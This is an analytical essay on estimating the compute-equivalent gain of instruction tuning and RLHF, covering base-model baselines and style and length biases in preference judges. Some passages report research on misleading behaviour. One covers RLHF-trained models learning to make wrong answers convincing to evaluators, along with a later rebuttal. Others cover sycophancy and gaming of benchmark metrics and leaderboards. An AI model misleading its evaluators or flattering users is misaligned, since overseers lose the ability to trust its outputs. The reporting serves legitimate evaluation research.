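Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on MT-Bench with nine base models, and the tuned version had the higher average score for all nine. On first turns alone, the base model with URIAL scored higher in two cases, Llama-2-70B and the first version of Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. The tuned version's lead was generally wider for newer models. The base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let the researchers use, scored 6.50 with URIAL, while the tuned GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 8.99.

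Zhao and colleagues tested a small and a large model in each of two families, which gives a slope for calculating the CEG against a well-prompted baseline. The calculation below assumes that both sizes in a family were trained on the same number of tokens. An asterisk marks values that required extrapolating beyond the larger base model.

| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | CEG | Both turns, URIAL | Both turns, tuned | CEG |
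|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 5.6 | 4.83 | 6.53 | 5.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 0.7 | 7.11 | 7.20 | 1.1* |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 37* | 5.75 | 7.86 | 1,100* |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 23* | 6.40 | 8.74 | 2,500* |

The value of 5.6 for Llama 2 7B is the most trustworthy because the tuned score lies between two base scores. For Llama 3, it is safest to give only a lower bound. The tuned 8B model beats the prompted 70B model on first turns, so the CEG is above 70/8 ≈ 9. Tuning was worth more than a good prompt for three of these four models, at least with GPT-4 as the judge.

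The values above 1,000 are artifacts of the prompt. URIAL's examples all stop after one answer and include no follow-up questions, so the base curve is nearly flat on the second turn, where the 70B model scores 5.09 and the 8B model 4.65. When Zhao and colleagues rewrote the three examples as two-turn conversations, the second-turn score of another model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn examples raised it to 6.71. The tuned version scored 7.73, so the lack of two-turn examples accounted for more than half of the original gap.

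Based on first-turn scores for Llama 3.1 8B, the multiplier falls as the prompt improves. The CEGs here are calculated from the first-turn slope of the Llama 3 family, about 0.92 points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Prompt for the base model | Base score | Gain from tuning | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.25 | 2.02 | 150 |
| URIAL's three examples | 6.95 | 1.32 | 27 |
| URIAL's three and three found by search | 7.81 | 0.46 | 3 |

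The tuned model scores 8.27 in every row. The last row probably understates the value of tuning, because the search chose examples by how much they raised the MT-Bench score itself. The slope is also uncertain because it comes from a related model family with one prompt. Even so, six examples cut the estimate by a factor of about 50, a larger change than most corrections to a multiplier can make.

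Adding more high-quality examples didn't close the gap, as scores levelled off after 10 to 30. Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with tuning on the same data, using as few as 3 examples and as many as 4,000. With good data, the two methods gave almost the same first-turn scores, but tuning was clearly better on second turns. This suggests that much of the developers' first-turn advantage comes from more and better data, including human preferences, and less of it from changing the parameters.

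Another of their experiments tested which parts of the examples matter. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, showing URIAL's three answers without the questions gave a score of 6.94, almost the same as the 6.99 for complete examples. Showing the questions without the answers gave 5.90, below the 6.52 for no examples. The model evidently benefits from seeing what a good answer looks like, which is close to what the elicitation argument predicts. But pairing each question with the wrong answer lowered the score to 5.04, so the content also has some effect.

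A reply to LIMA, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), questions whether style is all that tuning needs to teach. It compares Llama 3 8B tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with the same model tuned on 1,000 examples of a single task. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps, and SubQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining several facts. Training on the task did far better than training on general style, so better style alone doesn't bring out all the reasoning that a model can do with a little training. The result doesn't show whether the mathematics examples taught a new skill or brought out an old one, since a model that has learned to write out its steps may be using knowledge it already had.

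### What an elicitation gain is worth

It makes little difference to a user whether tuning added an ability or uncovered one the model already had. If someone asks a base model for help and it replies with three more questions, the reply is useless to them, even if a better prompt might have worked. Few people write prompts as carefully as researchers do, and InstructGPT won 71% of comparisons even against GPT-3 with a good prompt. A high multiplier from a preference test can therefore accurately reflect how much more useful a product became.

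If tuning mostly changes style and the facts come from pretraining, as Lin and colleagues argue, a tuned 1.3B model still has only a 1.3B model's knowledge. The larger untuned model has more knowledge but presents it badly, which a better prompt can fix. No prompt can supply the small model with facts it never learned. The elicitation argument therefore makes large multipliers more believable as claims about usefulness but less believable as claims about ability.

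Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that a base model's ability is hard to measure because its answer may not even be an attempt to be right. Pretraining rewards the most plausible continuation, and good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers and then explain the mistakes. A base model that has learned this pattern might continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is wrong. Better pretraining text doesn't remove the problem, since such passages are part of what makes a textbook good. The paper argues that instruction tuning does, because in the tuning data a correct and helpful response always follows the request.

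A base model's score can also overstate its reasoning ability. Chan and colleagues discuss a known mechanism in language models that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary", the name that hasn't been repeated. The same rule would complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C", reaching a valid conclusion without using logic.

They conclude that researchers shouldn't draw general lessons about reasoning from base models. A CEG doesn't depend on such lessons, because it compares only scores, not how a model arrived at them. But their argument does mean that we can't infer, as people commonly do, that a base model lacks an ability because it scores badly when given a bare question. Few-shot examples with correct answers reduce this problem by making a correct answer the plausible continuation.

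Sometimes the base model performs better than the tuned one. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) describe their entry in a competition to get models to recall facts, such as the area of a lake or the city where somebody died. The rules limited models to 32 billion parameters and prohibited searching and further training. They used Google's Gemma 3 27B and phrased each query as text to complete, for instance "The total area of Vygozero is", after a few finished examples. The base version scored 0.684 out of 1 this way, while the tuned version scored 0.568 through its chat interface. The base version also scored higher on each of the six types of fact.

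A separate test on 100 areas helps distinguish the effect of the prompt from the effect of tuning. Each figure is the share of areas for which the model's most frequent answer was correct.

| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

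The tuned Gemma 3 models did no better when given the base model's prompt, so the chat format didn't cause their lower scores. The untuned 12B model also beat the tuned 27B model. If compute is proportional to parameters, the CEG of tuning the larger model is below 12/27 ≈ 0.44 on this test. This bound isn't certain, because the two scores differ by only about two standard errors.

Khalil and Mourad believe that the Gemma 3 models lost facts in tuning. The results for the 27B model fit that explanation, since the share of areas for which the correct answer appeared in at least one of 8 to 12 attempts fell from 0.95 to 0.69. But the missing answers may only have become rare, and a little training on the completion format might bring them back. The loss was also much smaller for Gemma 2 and Mistral Nemo, so it depends on the tuning recipe. A benchmark of factual recall can therefore give a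 multiplier well below 1 for one model and close to 1 for another of the same size.

### Giving every model the same training first

The light-tuning baseline would settle many of these disputes, and one group has applied it on a large scale. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models of between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. They wanted to know why recent base models score higher than old ones for the same compute. To find out, they fitted

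A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the score from guessing. Below the threshold c, more compute brings no improvement, and above it accuracy rises with slope α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the lead of the newer models at equal compute. In the terms of a multiplier, θ is the gain g and α is the slope s.

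The newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same additional data, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 mathematics problems, and retested them. The lead disappeared because the old models, many of which had scored no better than guessing, improved a great deal while the new models gained little. In a further analysis, the remaining lead was −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The MMLU estimate is therefore fairly precise, but a real difference of several points on GSM8K could have gone undetected.

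This changes the apparent progress per unit of compute. The researchers drew one curve through the best scores at each level of compute for the older models and another for all the models, then measured the area between the two curves. The shared training reduced that area to a sixth of its former size. Most of the apparent gain in pretraining efficiency came from better preparation for the kind of question in the test.

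The researchers confirmed the explanation by changing the question format. HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions, normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model never sees the list of options and its answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability as a continuation. In that format, newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models had a large lead. Their lead on MMLU vanished in the cloze format, so they were better at multiple choice but didn't necessarily know more.

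The shared training also affects the slope, which simply subtracting scores would miss. On MMLU, older models without this training stay at the level of guessing up to about 10²² pretraining operations. After training on 64,000 examples, scores start to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, so learning the format was worth a factor of about 17 in compute at that threshold. The share of variation explained by a straight-line fit also rose from 0.63 to 0.95. Before the training, every Pythia model scored no better than guessing, so no CEG could be calculated for them. Afterwards, they followed the same trend as the other models. Where it is feasible, this training gives a fairer baseline and a more reliable curve.

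The method has limits. The lead of newer models shrank on five further benchmarks but remained significant on two, MMLU Pro and the hardest level of MATH. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the training questions had four. Cutting the test to four options made the remaining lead smaller and no longer significant, so the training has to match the test quite closely. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems could also teach a model some mathematics, not only the test format. Equal scores after such training therefore show that the newer models had no lasting advantage, but not that the older models had the ability all along.

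In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) address this weakness and compare base models directly with their tuned versions. They train each model with reinforcement learning, first on a single solved example and then on the test questions. In the second stage, the correct answers stay hidden, and the model is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. In published results, tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, outscore it by an average of 27 points. After the base and tuned models all went through this procedure, the average lead nearly vanished. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's outputs and kept its advantage.

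With one solved example and no other answers, the base model can't have learned much new mathematics, so this is better evidence for elicitation than the earlier experiment. But reinforcement learning on the test questions is itself a form of tuning. Wang and Heckel measured how much elaborate tuning adds to simple tuning, and a user who only has the untouched base model doesn't get those 27 points. Their method does appear more stable than supervised training. When they tuned the 1.5B model on four different sets of 1,000 solved problems, its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. Using a different solved example in their own method changed the score by less than one point.

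### When pretraining already contains instructions

All these baselines assume that an untuned model can be found. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose November 2023 as their dividing line because developers' reports began at about that time to describe pretraining that prepares a model for tests. The pretraining text for Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP Neo included instruction data, and some of the text for StableLM 2 was rewritten to resemble question answering. The mixes of pretraining text for Gemma and Llama 3 were chosen partly for their effect on benchmark scores. Each of these is still a base model by the usual definition, but its score already includes some of the benefit of instruction tuning.

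The effect is clear in small models. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, lists MMLU scores before and after tuning in the multiple-choice format, where guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Pretraining tokens (trillions) | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 | 23.0 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 | 31.2 | 45.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
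| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 | 50.1 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18 | 60.0 | 59.7 |

Tuning adds 14 to 17 points to the first two models and nothing to the other three. The Gamayun team attributes this to the amount of pretraining, arguing that models trained on more than 10 trillion tokens have already learned to handle multiple choice. OLMo 2 doesn't fit this explanation, because it gained nothing from tuning despite training on less than half as many tokens as Llama 3.2. It may instead have seen instruction data during pretraining, as its predecessor OLMo 1.7 did, but the table can't confirm this.

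Gamayun itself is a more direct test, since the team scored it before and after adding instruction data to its pretraining. The base model went from 29.0 to 43.9, and tuning then took it to 46.4. Tuning is worth 17.4 points measured from the earlier checkpoint and 2.5 from the later one. If ten times the compute would add 10 points, those gains correspond to CEGs of 55 and 1.8 for the same finished model. The team also increased the share of mathematics and general knowledge in the later stages of pretraining, so instruction data may not account for the base model's whole rise.

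Pretraining also teaches test formats, but more slowly than tuning. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when a model becomes able to produce facts in different test formats during pretraining. The model could complete sentences from 70,000 training steps, answer open questions from 85,000 and answer multiple-choice questions from 99,000. A negated form of multiple choice took until 868,000 steps, about 12 times as long as completion. A base model's progress on a multiple-choice benchmark is therefore partly progress in handling the format, so the slope s includes some of the learning that tuning also provides. A cloze version of the test gives a better estimate of how extra compute improves knowledge.

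Including instruction data in pretraining moves part of the benefit of tuning to an earlier stage, where a comparison of the base and tuned models no longer counts it. Low multipliers for recent models therefore don't contradict the high ones for GPT-3, which was trained before this practice spread. Using an older family only partly avoids the problem, since models like Pythia may score no better than guessing and leave no slope to work with. The best baseline for a recent model is a checkpoint from just before its developers added instruction data. Few people making these estimates will have one. Those who don't should state what is known about the pretraining text and treat the multiplier as the value of the final tuning stage only.

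## What judges reward besides ability

The choice of baseline decides what a tuned model competes against. In a preference test, the gain also depends on what the judges like. They may like an answer because it is long, neatly formatted or confident, and not only because it is right. Suppose the rating gain is the sum of a part due to ability and a part due to style. The multiplier is then a product, because

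10^((g_ability + g_style)/s) = 10^(g_ability/s) × 10^(g_style/s).

If ten times the compute is worth 74 points, InstructGPT's 156-point lead over prompted GPT-3 implies a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 130. If 50 of those points (an invented figure) came from style, the remaining 106 would imply a CEG of only 27.

### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) measured how much of RLHF's gain comes from longer answers. The researchers used PPO to further train supervised-tuned LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters, using reward models trained on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to questions. Stack ranks technical answers by their upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair, prompted to make one better and the other worse.

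The researchers grouped answers from before and after PPO by length, in bands 20 tokens wide, and compared rewards within each band. Rewards rise within the bands if PPO improves answers of a given length. If PPO only makes answers longer, the average reward still rises, because more answers fall into the longer bands, which have higher rewards.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
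| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO against SFT | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| The same, with a reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers against SFT | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is based on little data, because PPO more than doubled the answer length and few length bands contain many answers from both models. When the penalty for diverging from the SFT model was three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%.

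Because a reward model's score can differ from a judge's preference, Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that only measured how close an answer came to a target length. The resulting models beat the SFT model about as often as those trained normally. The judges were OpenAI models standing in for people, and may favor length themselves, but length alone did not determine their choices. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the divergence penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the model could only lengthen its answers by describing things more fully. If so, some of the gain credited to length came from the added content.

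In another variant on WebGPT, rescaling the reward during training kept answers to 128 tokens. Those answers won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO's 230-token answers, so the extra hundred tokens raised the reward model's score but made hardly any difference to the judges. The share due to length was about a third in Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, but it varies too much between tasks to deduct the same percentage from every multiplier.

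### Confidence and agreement

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to rate the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A second group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. In a regression of the ratings on the errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the source text lowered them much less, although they may matter more to someone who relies on the answer.

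To test whether tone hides errors, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or assertively. They checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared their counts with the crowd workers'. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers counted fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and claimed less.

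Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer was and its rated quality. They say they can't easily tell whether this is because people reward confidence or because good answers sound confident. They also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. They treat this finding as preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

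People may also prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers call a model's tendency to give such answers sycophancy. Hosking and colleagues cite one study in which training on preferences sacrificed some truthfulness for agreement and another in which larger models were more sycophantic. If both findings hold generally, agreement affects the slope s as well as the gain g, and it isn't obvious whether it biases the multiplier up or down. Agreement is also harder to count than words or headings.

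### When raters and benchmarks disagree

Tuning can change tone and format a great deal without adding knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT, most of which users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's. They rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

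The benchmark results were quite different. More imitation data brought little or no improvement on exam questions, programming or factual questions, and sometimes made scores worse. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia:

| Model | Untuned | Tuned on general ChatGPT conversations | Tuned on similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
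| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 (as released) | – |

After tuning on general conversations, the 13B model scored below the untuned 7B model. If both sizes were trained on the same number of tokens, the CEG is below 7/13 ≈ 0.54. Tuning on similar questions took the 7B model past the untuned 13B model, for a CEG above 13/7 ≈ 1.9. The data decided whether tuning helped or hurt, much as it did in the experiments with LIMA's examples. (The paper describes the test as three-shot in one place and zero-shot in another, so the format of this baseline is uncertain.)

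Gudibande and colleagues attribute the raters' enthusiasm to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untuned LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time. The tuned model did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered the same prompt again. GPT-4 classed 57% of the untuned model's answers as authoritative in tone, and 98% of the tuned model's. In one example, the imitation model explains a machine-learning method with the same overview, list and summary as ChatGPT, but its explanation is completely wrong.

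The raters did respond to ability, however. Their ratings levelled off with more imitation data but kept rising with the size of the base model. The human test left out programming, because crowd workers can't reliably judge it, so the two kinds of evidence didn't cover the same tasks.

A more worrying possibility is that RLHF teaches a model to make wrong answers convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a model reads a long story, picks one of two answers to a question and argues for it. In APPS, it writes a program. The researchers tuned 7-billion-parameter models on demonstrations, then applied PPO. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. For APPS, they rewarded programs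 for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Evaluators then had three minutes to check an answer about a story or ten minutes to check a program. They earned more for correct judgments.

| | QuALITY, specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of answers that evaluators approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
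| Share of wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Share of evaluators' judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first column, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had guessed. A multiplier based on approval would credit RLHF with a substantial gain here, whereas one based on correctness would be about 1. (Both would take the SFT model as the baseline, not an untuned one.)

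Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since seriously challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that the training process cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model never saw the story, so with this setup the model could learn to sound right but not to answer correctly.

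Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using the newer Llama 3.1, letting it reason before answering, and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full text. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the APPS experiment had also been cut short, but they didn't rerun it. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators can't check everything either. But their paper had presented the setup as standard practice.

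The reply didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how often people would approve the repaired model's wrong answers. The original data still show that approval can rise without an increase in correctness when training gives the model no way to be right. But they aren't a good estimate of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, and they don't justify reducing a multiplier for InstructGPT.

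### How AlpacaEval removes length

Researchers can also estimate the effect of length statistically and subtract it. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo judges each model's answers against those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, wanted to know what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They model the probability that the judge prefers model m to baseline b on instruction x as

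P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x.

The first term is the general difference in quality. In the second, d is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the judge's response to it. The function tanh levels off, so a very long answer gets little more credit than a long one. In the third, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ allows models to differ in how much difficulty affects them. The calculation has three steps:

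1. Estimate the difficulty γ_x of every instruction from all the models on the leaderboard together.
2. For each model separately, find the values of θ, φ and ψ that best predict the judge's choices.
3. Set d to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predicted probabilities over the 805 instructions.

The result behaves like an ordinary win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%.

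### How Chatbot Arena removes style

On Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site calculates its ratings by fitting a Bradley-Terry model as a regression, with one row of data per vote and one column per chatbot model. Each row has +1 for the model shown on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for the others. A model's rating is the fitted coefficient of its column.

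LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group behind the site, adds four more columns for style, which record the differences between the two answers in the number of tokens, headings, lists and pieces of bold text. Each difference is divided by the total for both answers, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as 20/60 = 0.33, while 520 against 500 counts as only 20/1,020 = 0.02. These values are then rescaled so that the four effects are comparable. The regression estimates how much each feature sways voters, and the model coefficients estimate each model's strength after accounting for those four features.

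The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer than that of an equally good rival wins 56% of votes, which is equivalent to a lead of 43 rating points. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists rises to 0.111, evidently because longer answers contain more lists.

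Correcting for style left the top of the ranking unchanged but moved two small models down, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. This matters for compute multipliers because a high multiplier is often based on a small model ranking close to a large one, and style can raise the small model's rank.

AlpacaEval's method fits a separate length effect for each model, while this one assumes the same effect for all models. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emojis and emotional tone to the list of features. Neither site's correction has a term for agreement with the user. Style control has spread to other leaderboards, including Scale AI's SEAL Showdown (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025).

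### A corrected multiplier

Dubois and colleagues tested their length correction by telling models to "Answer with as much detail as possible." With this instruction, GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with its own usual answers before the correction and 51.6% after it. The training was the same on both sides, so any compute multiplier well above 1 would have to come from presentation.

The uncorrected win rate corresponds to a lead of 102 rating points, and the corrected win rate to a lead of 11. Nobody has measured the slope for this judge, so the table uses two values from the InstructGPT calculation.

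| | Win rate | Gain g | CEG if s = 74 | CEG if s = 147 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 64.3% | 102 points | 24 | 5.0 |
| Corrected for length | 51.6% | 11 points | 1.4 | 1.2 |

One sentence in the prompt would have passed for a 24-fold increase in pretraining compute.

The same correction can erase the difference between two models. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, a preference-tuned version of the open model Mistral (listed as Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, using the best of 16 attempts) had an uncorrected win rate of 34.9%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had 15.8% against the same opponent, with answers less than half as long. That put the open model 182 Elo points ahead. The corrected win rates are 30.0% for the open model and 30.2% for GPT-4.

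The slope needs correcting as well as the gain, because it also includes style. In the Guanaco family, also on that leaderboard, the 13B model leads the 7B by 34 points before the correction and by 6 after it, because its answers are longer. Both win rates are around 3%, so these leads could easily be chance. But if larger models generally write longer answers, correcting for length lowers the slope. If the slope falls by a greater proportion than the gain, the correction will raise the multiplier.

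### What the correction may wrongly remove

Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable influence on the judge, but sometimes the extra words make an answer better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps makes the answer both longer and better. The regression then attributes part of the improvement to length. Arena, which now runs the leaderboard, gives a similar warning about the correction for tone, since cheerful answers may also tend to be better.

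An attack on AlpacaEval shows how badly the regression can misattribute quality. The attacker cuts each of a model's answers to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly all the losses then involve short answers, so the regression attributes them to length and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. When GPT-4's answers were cut this way, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but a simple length correction raised it to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the result to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

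Real models can show a milder version of the same pattern. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible, its win rate was 22.9% before the correction and 41.9% after it. The remaining shortfall might come from length bias that the correction didn't remove, or from information that the short answers left out. Separating the two would require varying length at random while keeping the content fixed, which is why LMSYS proposed randomized trials.

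The corrections also don't account for what the user asked for. If a user requests a bulleted list and only one model supplies it, the Arena regression records a difference in style, but a multiplier meant to measure instruction following should include that difference in the gain.

### When the leaderboard becomes the target

Developers who know how a preference test works can train for it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million Chatbot Arena comparisons covering 243 models. They found that the site let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. (Some of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, as they disclose.)

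Choosing the best of 27 scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. With normally distributed errors, the highest of 27 measurements averages about two standard errors above the true value. If the standard error were 10 points, selection alone would add about 20 points, which would multiply the CEG by 1.4 or 1.9, depending on which of the two slopes above is used. In practice the versions differ, so selection also favors whichever one appeals most to Arena's voters.

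Singh and colleagues point out that the version of a model on the leaderboard may not be the one the public can use, citing coverage of Llama 4 Maverick. Anyone who combines a leaderboard rating with a released model's compute should first check that both belong to the same model.

Access to the site's data helps too. In a controlled experiment, raising the share of Arena data in tuning from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. This gain of 204 points would imply a CEG of 24 with the steeper slope and more than 500 with the other. Some of the gain may be real progress on the kinds of requests Arena's users make, but the test prompts were like those in the tuning data. InstructGPT had the same advantage when OpenAI tested it on prompts from OpenAI's own customers. Access to Arena data is also uneven. By the paper's estimate,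 Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%.

### How well preference ratings track other measures

Correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement is uncertain (p = 0.07). Both tests measure preference and may share the same biases, so a high correlation between them doesn't establish that either is valid. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of language-model judges with results on SOS-Bench, a large collection of existing benchmarks, and found no correlation between those preferences and more concrete measures of alignment. This result concerns automatic judges, so it doesn't carry over directly to the people who rated InstructGPT.

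A rank correlation also doesn't measure the distances between models, which a multiplier depends on. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same five competitors, and all three ranked them in the same order. Yet the June 2023 version of GPT-4 won 34.3% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when Mistral Large was the judge and 20.5% when Claude 3 Opus was, which are deficits of 113 and 235 points. For a fixed slope, doubling the gap squares the multiplier, so two judges that rank the models identically could give CEGs of 10 and 100.

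### What benchmarks miss

Human judges also catch serious failures that some benchmarks miss. Hosking and colleagues sometimes slipped in an answer to a different request, and crowd workers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. The workers also reliably spotted refusals. Irrelevance and refusal make an answer useless, but a multiple-choice benchmark that compares the probabilities of fixed options can't detect either, because the model never writes an answer.

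Some of what looks like style is also useful. The researchers found that answers in more complex language contained fewer factual errors, so readers have some reason to trust such answers somewhat more. Gudibande and colleagues were surprised by how much better their imitation models stayed on task than the base models, which often failed to follow instructions. The tuned models also produced less toxic text. Both changes help users, but Natural Questions scores don't reflect them.

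Whether to correct a multiplier for style therefore depends on the claim it supports. If the claim is that tuning made a model more capable, a corrected win rate is better evidence than an uncorrected one, and checking whether the answers are right is better still. If the claim is that people find the model more useful, removing everything that correlates with length will probably understate the gain. Publishing both the corrected and uncorrected multipliers, with the slope corrected in the same way as the gain, lets readers see how much the correction matters.

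## How the multiplier varies with model size and training recipe

Even with a fair baseline and a correction for style, a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is measured on particular models tuned in a particular way. It may not hold for another model, because most of the evidence suggests that size and recipe matter. In the MT-Bench results of Zhao and colleagues, tuning was worth a factor of 5.6 over a good prompt for Llama 2 7B but only 0.7 for Llama 2 70B.

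### Small models that lose from tuning

Size alone evidently doesn't decide whether instruction tuning helps. Tuning on FLAN's data lowered held-out scores for LaMDA models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, possibly because learning dozens of tasks takes up most of a small model's capacity. But the later Flan Collection helped models far smaller than that, and the 3B version of T0 beat its untuned 11B counterpart on most held-out datasets. The models in both cases started from T5, whose pretraining on filling gaps in text probably left it more to gain from tuning.

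RLHF can also hurt small models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) applied it to models of up to 52 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy on seven public benchmarks, including HellaSwag and TriviaQA. Without solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot), RLHF lowered the average for small models but raised it for the 13B and 52B models. With solved examples (few-shot), the two large models scored about the same before and after RLHF. Where the base scores rise with compute, the CEG is therefore below 1 for the small models, above 1 for the large ones zero-shot, and about 1 for the large ones few-shot. Bai, Jones and colleagues warn in a footnote that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones.

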